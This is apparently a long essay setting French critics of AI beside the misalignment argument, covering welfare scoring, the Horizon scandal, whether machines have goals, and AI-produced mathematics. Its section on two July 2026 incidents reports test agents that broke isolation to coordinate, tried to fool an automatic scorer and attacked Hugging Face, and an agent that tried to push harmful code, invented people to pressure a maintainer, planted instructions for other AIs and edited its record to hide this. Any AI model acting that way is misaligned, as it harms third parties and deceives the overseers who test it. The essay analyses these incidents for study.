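The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, has used a score since around 2010 to choose which households to inspect. The score estimates the risk that the agency has overpaid a household, usually because of a mistake in the household's declarations. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions, in which low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised a household's score.

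In October 2024 fifteen organizations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the system. They argued that it discriminates against the poor and breaches data protection law. CNAF replies that the score only selects files and that an employee carries out each inspection and decides what follows. The case was still pending at the end of 2025.

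Rouvroy and Berns explain this case better than Sadin does. The agency anticipates an error and sends an inspector, who may find nothing wrong. It doesn't tell families their score or ask them to do anything about it, and only the inspector receives something like an instruction.

Sadin's thesis still describes part of what happens. A high score reflects how often mistakes occurred in similar households, but it puts one family under suspicion, which they must answer, sometimes with months of bank statements. After the SCHUFA ruling, the family could argue that the score already amounted to an important decision. CNAF could reply that an inspection, unlike the refusal of a loan, leaves the outcome open. A judge would have to decide how much harm an inspection does by itself.

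### Refusal instead of a remedy

Stiegler thought that every technique is a *pharmakon*, so he looked for practices that could make even a harmful one useful. Sadin mostly looks for what people should refuse. In the 2018 article he calls for rejecting devices that violate human integrity and dignity, and in the 2025 book he regrets that politicians did not respond to ChatGPT by calling for an outright ban. But in the article for Green Left, he does not object to systems that help aircraft use less energy, because people remain in charge of them.

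This reflects a view of human beings different from Stiegler's. Sutherland shows that Sadin defends natural faculties and a "natural right to use our subjectivity", which technology threatens from outside. Stiegler holds that nobody has such faculties without tools and teachers. Sutherland similarly objects that Sadin can't explain how people acquire the powers he wants to protect. He adds that if every technique threatens freedom, people can only keep purifying themselves in pursuit of an ideal they will never reach. He nevertheless thinks events have largely justified Sadin's pessimism.

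Sadin's example of the nightingales partly answers Sutherland, because he says explicitly that their talent is not innate. He is closer to Stiegler here than his talk of natural rights suggests. But he also claims that only a few determined individuals or groups ever recover an ability they have given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A large institution can therefore reverse such a loss if it still has people who know the skill and a reason to pay them. Sadin's refusal would be more practical if it included keeping people who can teach these skills.

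### Who gives the machine its authority

Sadin agrees with Alombert, who rejects comparisons between machines and minds, that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name. He also warns that people may come to see these systems as "agents living their own lives". Yet he himself writes that AI imposes its law, whispers in our ears and acts as a superego. He dismisses the fear that AI could exterminate humanity as a fantasy about a jealous rival, but credits trading programs with "decisional autonomy". These positions are consistent, because he means only that the programs buy and sell without anyone's prior approval. Still, his idea of a machine that commands is hard to distinguish from the idea of an artificial agent, which Alombert wants to abandon.

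Alombert argues in La Vie des idées (2025) that fear of a digital mind misstates a real problem, because people are actually facing a new industrial revolution. On this view, a score has authority because banks, employers and courts agree to rely on it, and they could stop. Sutherland adds that the companies involved compete with one another and want profits, so they hardly share one plan for governing the world. Palese's *Artificial Truth* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty. Like Sadin, Palese thinks that algorithmic systems are changing what counts as true, but draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, for whom authority depends on social recognition.

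Sadin can accept most of the objection. In the 2018 article he writes that computer systems have the role of stating the truth, then corrects himself to say that "we" give it to them. The coalition he described to Libération consists entirely of people and institutions. His best reply is that authority, once given, is difficult to take back. If a customer defaults, a loan officer has to explain herself only if she overrode the score, so she soon learns to follow it without being ordered to. Sadin also points out that these systems work so fast that stopping to examine a case begins to look like a fault.

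British courts, for example, convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices between 1999 and 2015, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon had often shown shortfalls that didn't exist. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office held most of the evidence. Hundreds of the convictions stood until an Act of Parliament quashed them together in 2024. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, which suggests that Sadin is wrong to think this kind of authority came with AI.

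## Does the danger require that AI has goals of its own?

The Horizon accounting system pursued no goal, yet people went to prison because courts trusted it. A machine can therefore do great harm without aiming at anything. But people who warn about misaligned superintelligence are worried about a more specific danger, a very capable machine that keeps working towards some outcome while people try to stop it. Whether such a machine needs goals depends on what "goal" means.

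### Desire, representation and steering

A hungry hiker on her way to a village has a goal in every ordinary sense. She wants food, has a rough map in her head, and looks for another way across if a bridge has collapsed. Simpler systems have only some of these features. A satnav stores the destination and works out a new route after a wrong turn, but it doesn't care whether the driver arrives. The bacterium *E. coli* usually ends up near sugar wherever it starts, although it stores no destination. It tends to keep swimming while the sugar concentration rises and to turn in a random direction otherwise.

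"Goal" can mean a felt desire, an internal representation of an outcome, or reliable steering towards one. Steering comes in degrees. A marble rolling downhill stops in the first hollow, while a hiker can cope with a missing bridge, a closed shop and a language barrier. Steering can be tested without a theory of consciousness, by blocking a route and watching what happens. The misalignment argument needs steering that survives many obstacles, including human interference. A machine capable of this would probably have to represent the people interfering somehow, but it wouldn't have to feel any desire.

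French critics mostly deny that AI has goals of its own. Ganascia says that machines have no will, and Alombert follows Simondon in denying them a soul or an autonomous existence. A satnav has neither a soul nor a will, but it still directs drivers. A guided missile isn't autonomous in Simondon's sense, since it depends on the people who build and launch it, but they may be unable to call it back.

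In his conversation with Alombert and colleagues, Henri Verdier remarked that stories about an AI starting a nuclear war always begin with the AI having no grasp of reality. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is an exception, since it predicts the world better than people do. Still, Verdier's remark shows that an AI's lack of a mind is no reason to feel safe.

Hui is more willing than Alombert to accept that machines have representations. He cites Brian Cantwell Smith, who argues that a machine's states can be about something even if they aren't about it in the way human thoughts are. Hui calls it fundamental to separate machine meaning from human meaning, but only a first step. The language model that kept track of chess pieces fits this view.

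Stiegler comes closest to the misalignment argument, because his Shanghai definition of intelligence requires an aim but no conscious representation of it. In the same passage he called intelligence "what orients behaviour" and recalled a drawing in which the biologist Francisco Varela ridiculed the representational hypothesis. Much like Omohundro's definition, Stiegler's includes the steering of behaviour but not desire, and gives little weight to representation.

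A follower of Stiegler could object that he was defining the intelligence of living beings and that a machine is only an organ of the people who use it, which is a fair interpretation of the lecture. But then a company and its machines steer together, and one can still ask whether they are heading for something that nobody involved chose. Stiegler asked such questions himself, and he had no objection to predicting catastrophe, since in the same lecture he cited a warning by 15,364 scientists about threats to life on Earth.

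### Six premises and the French replies

The following table sets each premise of the misalignment argument beside the French argument that comes nearest to it.

| Premise | Nearest French argument | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a machine that far surpasses them at prediction and planning. | Calculation cannot produce anything new (Longo, Montévil). General AI is unsustainable (Alombert). | Challenges it |
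| The machine will steer towards some outcomes. | Machines have no will or mind (Ganascia, Alombert). | Beside the point |
| High intelligence does not make those outcomes good. | Calculation is not reason (Stiegler). | Supports it |
| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals, and tests may not show this. | Machines serve the objectives we assign (Ganascia). | Denies it, against the evidence |
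| For most goals, the machine would do better by staying on and gaining resources. | None that addresses it directly | Leaves it unanswered |
| People will not be able to stop the machine. | People lose the skills they hand over (Stiegler, Alombert). | Makes it more likely |

The clearest disagreement is about whether people can build such a machine. In June 2026 Alombert said that developing general AI was not sustainable economically, ecologically or socially. If companies ran out of money or electricity before building it, nobody would have to worry about controlling it, but they could also finish it before they ran out.

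Stiegler's view of reason unexpectedly supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If calculation and reason are as different as Stiegler thought, we should not expect a machine to become wiser as it gets better at calculating. A philosopher who believed that intelligence brings goodness would have much stronger grounds to reject Bostrom's thesis.

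One of Hui's observations supports the premise about training. A learning machine needs people to tell it which decisions were right, and Hui points out that companies employ cheap labour in developing countries to do this. If a worker has a minute to judge an answer, training favours answers that look right within a minute, which are usually but not always right.

Nobody in Stiegler's circle has answered the claim about instrumental convergence. Its members could rightly reply that companies and states are acquiring resources and resisting control, but machines could do so too. A company that wants more computing power may well build a machine that also performs its tasks better with more of it.

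Hui's comparison of AI with aeroplanes is of limited help in judging whether people could stop the machine, because an aeroplane cannot look for a way round an order to stay on the ground. Stiegler's and Alombert's warnings about lost skills suggest, by contrast, that people might struggle to stop it.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checked Good and Bostrom's reasoning against the record of 2023 to 2025 and found that none of the phenomena it requires had been observed. Seven months later, two incidents provided new evidence about steering, though neither involved a superintelligence or killed anyone.

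On 8 July OpenAI began testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task unaided. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

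Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which the makers of the test had included by mistake. They tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignments.

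Much of this effort rested on the agents' false belief that the scorer would also check how they had found their answers. They had worked out within hours which answers it expected. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built a check on how the answers were found, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI programs to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals marked in the text. Commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader complains that OpenAI set the terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. He wants investigators to have access like that of the American board that investigates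 plane crashes.

The second case came to light on 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

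AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by exceeding the limits.

### The machines' ends or the companies' mistakes

Someone who accepts the misalignment argument can point out that nobody at OpenAI asked for a collective project, let alone an attack on another company. The agents steered around obstacles, finding a way to communicate when isolation blocked them and looking for ways to deceive the scorer when they thought it would catch them. Their behavior also fits instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks sought the same information. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it may be the last.

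An organologist would begin with the people responsible, who included impossible tasks, connected agents that should have been separate, and decided to launch tens of thousands of them. OpenAI called one of the models involved the "highly-persistent internal model". Companies compete to sell persistence because an agent that gives up on difficult work is worth less to customers. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

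This account is also a reason not to take the agents' words too literally. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it found the others, but a model trained on human writing could produce that phrase without being excited. Another agent refused to join the attack because it judged it malicious, and a reader of the LessWrong version asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. Alombert would probably say that readers who look for virtuous agents forget to ask who ran the test.

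OpenAI's scoring rule can't fully explain the attack, because the agents were reacting to a rule that didn't exist. Any explanation of their behaviour has to include what they expected a scorer to do, which involves representation as well as steering. Mistakes in the set-up don't fully explain what happened at AISI either, because in some runs the agent exceeded the limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

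The differences between models support the same conclusion. If each run used one model, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. The test was the same, so the model mattered as well as the surroundings. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other models may also have been too weak to try anything similar, in which case their good behaviour shows little about their goals.

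The incidents don't, however, show machines with ambitions of their own. OpenAI had told its agents to pass a test, and they were still trying to pass it. But nobody had asked them to use the means they did, or to seek a pass instead of a solution. The misalignment argument depends on this kind of gap between instruction and behaviour, but it also requires the gap to last and to become dangerous in a far more capable machine. Staff stopped the AISI agents fairly easily, ending all the runs within an hour of the alarm, although AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

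### What to expect in the next case

The two accounts overlap, since bad scoring and hurried companies are among the reasons training might produce unintended steering. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone corrects the mistakes.

If the tendency belongs to the model, it should persist when other institutions use the model. Agents should take unsanctioned actions even when they can solve the task and the prompt contains no errors, and those actions should become more effective as models improve. Better monitoring would reduce the number of such actions that people see, partly because some agents would hide what they were doing.

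If the tendency comes from the arrangement, incidents should cluster where tasks are impossible, controls are loose and companies are in a hurry. The incidents should nearly disappear after a laboratory repairs its tests, even with a more capable model. They should return when a competitor's release leaves less time for checking.

AISI could compare the predictions by running Mythos 5 a thousand times on solvable tasks and a thousand times on impossible ones, with everything else unchanged. If it found unsanctioned actions in 200 of the impossible runs and none of the solvable ones, the task would explain almost all of them. If it found them in 200 of the impossible runs and 150 of the solvable ones, the model would have to explain most of them.

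Even the first result would be only somewhat reassuring. Ordinary work includes many tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as meeting a deadline that has already passed, and nobody labels them in advance. A person who needs an agent to behave well in those cases can't count on an institution never to make mistakes.

### Where the two camps have met

French philosophers of technology and French advocates of AI safety have had some contact, mostly on subjects other than extinction. The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang has ties to both groups. In 2019 he and El Mahdi El Mhamdi published *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, a book on making AI reliably beneficial. Alombert praises Tournesol, the recommendation project he co-founded, and cites *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024), which he wrote with Jean-Lou Fourquet, on industrial disinformation.

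He contributed a chapter to *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, a collective volume that Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2025) edited to get beyond "transhumanist mythologies". According to its title, the chapter addresses three philosophical questions about digital democracy. A seminar programme from ISC-PIF, a Paris complex systems institute, lists a talk by him with the same title in a session with Alombert.

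Alignment researchers and Alombert can both criticize a recommendation algorithm without supposing that it wants anything. A video platform scores its program by how long people watch. Outrage keeps them watching, so the program learns to recommend it, although no manager asked for outrage. An alignment researcher can call this a badly chosen objective, and Alombert can call it a business model that sells people's attention.

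They disagree more about the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. Alombert places it in the mythology of the singularity because it warned of "digital minds", though she doesn't deny that the technology may be dangerous. But the letter also blamed a race between laboratories, and before it mentioned nonhuman minds, it asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, a question Alombert could have raised.

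Two French organizations now campaign on the risk of losing control of AI. The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) helped organize an international appeal in September 2025 calling on governments to agree on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. Pause IA, the French branch of an international movement, wants to halt the training of the most powerful general models until people know how to make them safe. In *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, Jahier (2026) published interviews in the same issue of a Belgian review with Maxime Fournes of Pause AI and with Le Mouton numérique, a collective that criticizes digital technology on social grounds.

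Alombert's practical proposals are closer to these campaigns than her philosophy suggests. In June 2026 she recommended small, specialized models with controlled data, used for tasks that people have collectively decided to automate. A country that followed this advice would build nothing that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban. She also warned that attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in what the agents read. Some weeks later, one of the agents at AISI tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems, so the attacker could also be an AI.

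Hui, by contrast, would rather suspend the stereotype of humanlike machines than suspend development. The incidents give a reason to pause development even for someone who largely drops the stereotype. Everything the agents did can be described in terms of steering and representation, and it is no less worrying when described that way.

### What would change their minds

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports questions that METR wants outside researchers to answer, including whether a developer can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would remove the cause. METR also wants to know whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

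Suppose OpenAI traced the behaviour to a few training runs that had rewarded cheating, retrained the model without them, and found that it reported impossible tasks as impossible. If this fix kept working over several generations of more capable models, the premise that training can't reliably produce the intended goals would be much weaker. A single success shouldn't persuade anyone, because the model might have learned only to behave well during tests.

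Because Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the behaviour of weaker systems, good behaviour could not easily refute them. In fairness to their critics, they should say what other evidence they would accept. Such evidence might come from a method of reading a model's internal representations. Researchers could first check that the method finds hidden aims they have deliberately planted. If it then found none in an ordinary model, that would be evidence about more than the model's behaviour.

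Alombert and the organologists would have reason to change their minds if the same model misbehaved in similar ways at a company, a university and a public hospital, even when its tasks were solvable and cheating brought no benefit. They could still attribute the tendency to the company that trained the model, but they would have to accept that it had become a property of the model itself, which the hospital could not remove by changing its own rules.

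No observation of this kind could show that the machine felt a desire. Critics can therefore go on denying that it does, but their denial is compatible with anything the machine might do, so it gives no protection against the machine. The maintainer could refuse the harmful code without knowing whether anything had wanted him to accept it, because he was able to recognize that something was wrong with the code and had the authority to reject it.

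## Can calculation produce anything new?

If Longo and Montévil are right that calculation cannot produce anything new, I. J. Good's chain of self-improving machines would stop. A fair test of their claim requires deciding what counts as new before looking at what machines have done.

### What would count as a bifurcation

Stiegler's definition of a bifurcation, a change of course that nobody could have derived from earlier probabilities, is too strict to use as a test. A program that listed every formal proof in order of length would eventually reach any proof that people have ever formalized, so being derivable in principle can't disqualify a discovery. Nor is it fair to demand an idea without ancestors. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", and Montévil's own example of novelty is a set of jawbones that became ear bones.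 A fairer test has four conditions:

1. People who know the field did not expect the result, or expected the opposite.
2. The decisive step does not appear in earlier work, and nobody suggested it to the machine.
3. That step introduces a concept, or carries one into a field where it had never worked before.
4. Other people then change what they do, including on problems that nobody had given the machine.

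Galileo's principle of inertia passes, and so would many lesser human discoveries.

### From move 37 to the unit distances

On 10 March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move looked like a mistake to some commentators. AlphaGo had learned from human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move, and its estimate for this one was about one in 10,000. It played the move anyway because its search favoured the resulting positions. Calculation from past records can therefore produce moves that those records make improbable. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and found that people made better decisions and tried more new moves after programs like AlphaGo appeared. Move 37 still doesn't meet the third condition, because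 it was a strong and unexpected move but not a concept.

Mathematics is a better place to look for concepts, but the second condition has to be applied carefully there. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers containing the answers.

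The best case is from May 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Erdős. He asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) adds that the mathematician Will Sawin later set δ at 0.014, which is tiny but enough for a refutation. According to Quanta Magazine, the model's solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques solved other important problems.

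Longo lists the "metaphorical transfer" of concepts to new areas among the human abilities that differ entirely from composing text by probability. The unit-distance proof looks very much like such a transfer. It seems to meet all four conditions, although the second is uncertain because AI companies have rarely disclosed how far mathematicians guided the search.

Other results are closer to what Longo would expect. In August 2026 OpenAI's model Astra proved that some groups, in the algebraic sense, cannot be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step to ideas in papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the combination "creative and at the same time elementary". In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists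 use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. The proof extends work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This suggests that the proof is an important achievement but doesn't take the field in a new direction.

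### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on a fixed set of 68 conjectures, so that failures would be counted as well as successes. All were open in August 2026, and Thomas Bloom had picked them as the hardest and most interesting of Erdős's remaining problems. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a time limit of 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and four other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, many with larger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

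Erdős posed one of those three in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 in the first set and 7/16 in the second, and mathematicians had brought it down to about 0.22 in larger sets. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

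Adamczewski and Bloom don't claim that the solutions contain important new ideas. A small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, may be enough to solve a famous problem, and experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea. Their benchmark also supplies the questions, so it can't test whether a machine finds good ones. A follower of Stiegler could fairly say that reason was needed to find the questions rather than to answer them.

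According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had already solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims some success on roughly 9 per cent of them. It claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

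Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42 per cent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but worries about the proofs that no computer has checked.

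Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the statement proved is the famous problem, because Lean can't check this. The proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes.

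Some of the October questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model generated them. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, machines have begun to generate questions, a part of mathematical work that the Erdős benchmark left out.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November after working with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found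 a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial later steps. Because Alpöge chose the direction, the proof doesn't meet the second condition if judged as a discovery by a machine alone.

This year's machine proofs still pose a problem for Longo's claim that any new proof in mathematics generally requires new concepts. Either machines have been inventing concepts all year, or they can go a very long way in mathematics without them. Longo also doubted that language models could produce proofs by contradiction, but the Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines and almost certainly uses contradiction somewhere.

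A possible new concept appeared a few days later. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several results in theoretical computer science share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers that generalize matrices), and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. If human mathematicians confirm this, the framework would meet the third condition more clearly than anything before it.

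An example from biology is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a Copenhagen group replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery does not meet the second condition.

### Sameness where nobody can check

The evidence that AI makes texts more alike is also strong. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. They put 100 of these to many language models, 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79 per cent of the questions, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different companies' models also gave similar answers, with averages between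 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver.

Training models on their own output can worsen the loss of rare expressions. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare expressions disappeared first, as Stiegler would have predicted. But the damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

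Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year how much depends on keeping the old data. In a simple statistical model, suppose that the first generation makes an error of 1. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows to 10 by the tenth generation. If the output is added to the earlier data, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

and it never passes 1.65, however many generations follow. A culture that stopped producing or keeping human writing would have reason to worry, but models do not inevitably decay.

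Another DeepMind program had already shown that a machine can improve by learning from its own output. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from games against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program could discard its bad ideas. Lean similarly determines whether a proof is valid. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have an over 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker then finds.

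Nobody has such a checker for metaphors. Developers train models on human preferences, and Jiang and colleagues found that the programs that stand in for human judges do worse where people's tastes differ. Training therefore tends to favour safe answers that most people find acceptable. Astra's repeated successes on the Erdős problems, by contrast, show some variety. Bloom's first impression was that six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and four proofs of another also used three.

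So machines can originate results and still make most writing more alike. For Good's chain, the ability to originate results matters more. Engineers can test whether a new chip is faster or a new training method costs less, which makes much of machine design more like proofs than metaphors. But they can't as easily test whether the new machine is wise or has good goals.

### When a proof becomes knowledge

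Stiegler's followers can reasonably reply that a proof becomes knowledge only when a community takes it up. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), he says he doesn't know whether anyone yet understands the proof. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, adds that mathematics has always involved building and understanding structures as well as proving results. Winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in September that ideas conceived by AI would never be fully alive unless trained mathematicians cared for them, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). They feared for the chain through which mathematicians pass on their knowledge.

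A mathematician who cites a theorem she can't explain is proletarianized in Stiegler's sense, like a driver who follows her satnav. This harm can be avoided when people make a machine's result their own. Nine mathematicians did so in a paper accompanying the unit-distance proof, and Bloom's lattices are another example. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

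But the reply replaces the original claim rather than defending it. Longo and Montévil said that machines could not produce novelty, which would have limited what anyone could build. According to the reply, people may fail to absorb what machines produce, but that would not limit what anyone could build. A better chip design works whether or not a community has understood it, and a machine whose results nobody can follow is, if anything, harder to supervise.

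### A result that would settle it

The third and fourth conditions suggest a decisive experiment. Before a new model starts work, specialists would list every approach they consider promising in several fields of mathematics and seal the list. The model would then choose its own questions without human guidance, and its developer would publish all the prompts and failures. Referees would record each definition the model introduced that was not on the list or in earlier papers. Five years later, they would count how many of those definitions mathematicians were using on other problems and compare that figure with the one for definitions people had introduced in the same fields.

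If the machine's definitions stayed in use about as long as the human ones, the claim that calculation cannot produce anything new would be false. If the model had solved hundreds of problems but none of its definitions had stayed in use after that, Longo's distinction between finding correlations and inventing concepts would have real support, at least for machines of that kind. The referees should count uses by people and uses by other machines separately, because only use by people would show that the definitions had become knowledge in Stiegler's sense, while use by other machines would be enough for Good's chain to continue.

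## Does calling superintelligence an ideology show that it is false?

Most of the French critics never looked for a weak link in Good's chain. They asked who tells the story of superintelligence, and why. Stiegler saw marketing, Ganascia suspected technology firms of political ambition, and Hui accused the industry of fulfilling its own predictions about jobs. Criticism of this kind often mixes four claims:

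1. The belief serves the people who promote it.
2. It draws attention away from present harms.
3. It helps to bring about what it predicts.
4. It is false.

The first three can all be true without the fourth. For example, *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces forecasts of superintelligence to science fiction, religious longing, charlatanism and business interests. Most of this is about who believes the forecast and why. But Grba also argues that the forecast is wrong, because he sees no reason why software built for a fixed goal would work out the concept of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom argues instead that a machine would seek power as a means, whatever its ultimate purpose. The link with science fiction doesn't show which of them is right.

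### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but he was right about the structure.

The origin of a belief does matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. A scientist with nothing to gain then warns her about it. If such a scientist would give the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, her estimate should rise to

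(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

A company that profits from the warning might give it with probability 0.9 in either case. Replacing both 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives 0.1 again, so the company's warning gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate of 10 per cent.

Motives matter less when readers can examine the reasons for a claim themselves. They can assess the premises of the misalignment argument without trusting anyone who sells AI, but they can't assess an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction that way if it comes without reasons.

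*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the companies didn't invent the worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also cites a transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei debated the subject with Yudkowsky. Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, did not yet have a job in technology. This is good evidence that the worry is older than the business interest, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because researchers can pick up an idea from one another and nobody has a record of forecasting such events.

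### Does talk of extinction distract people?

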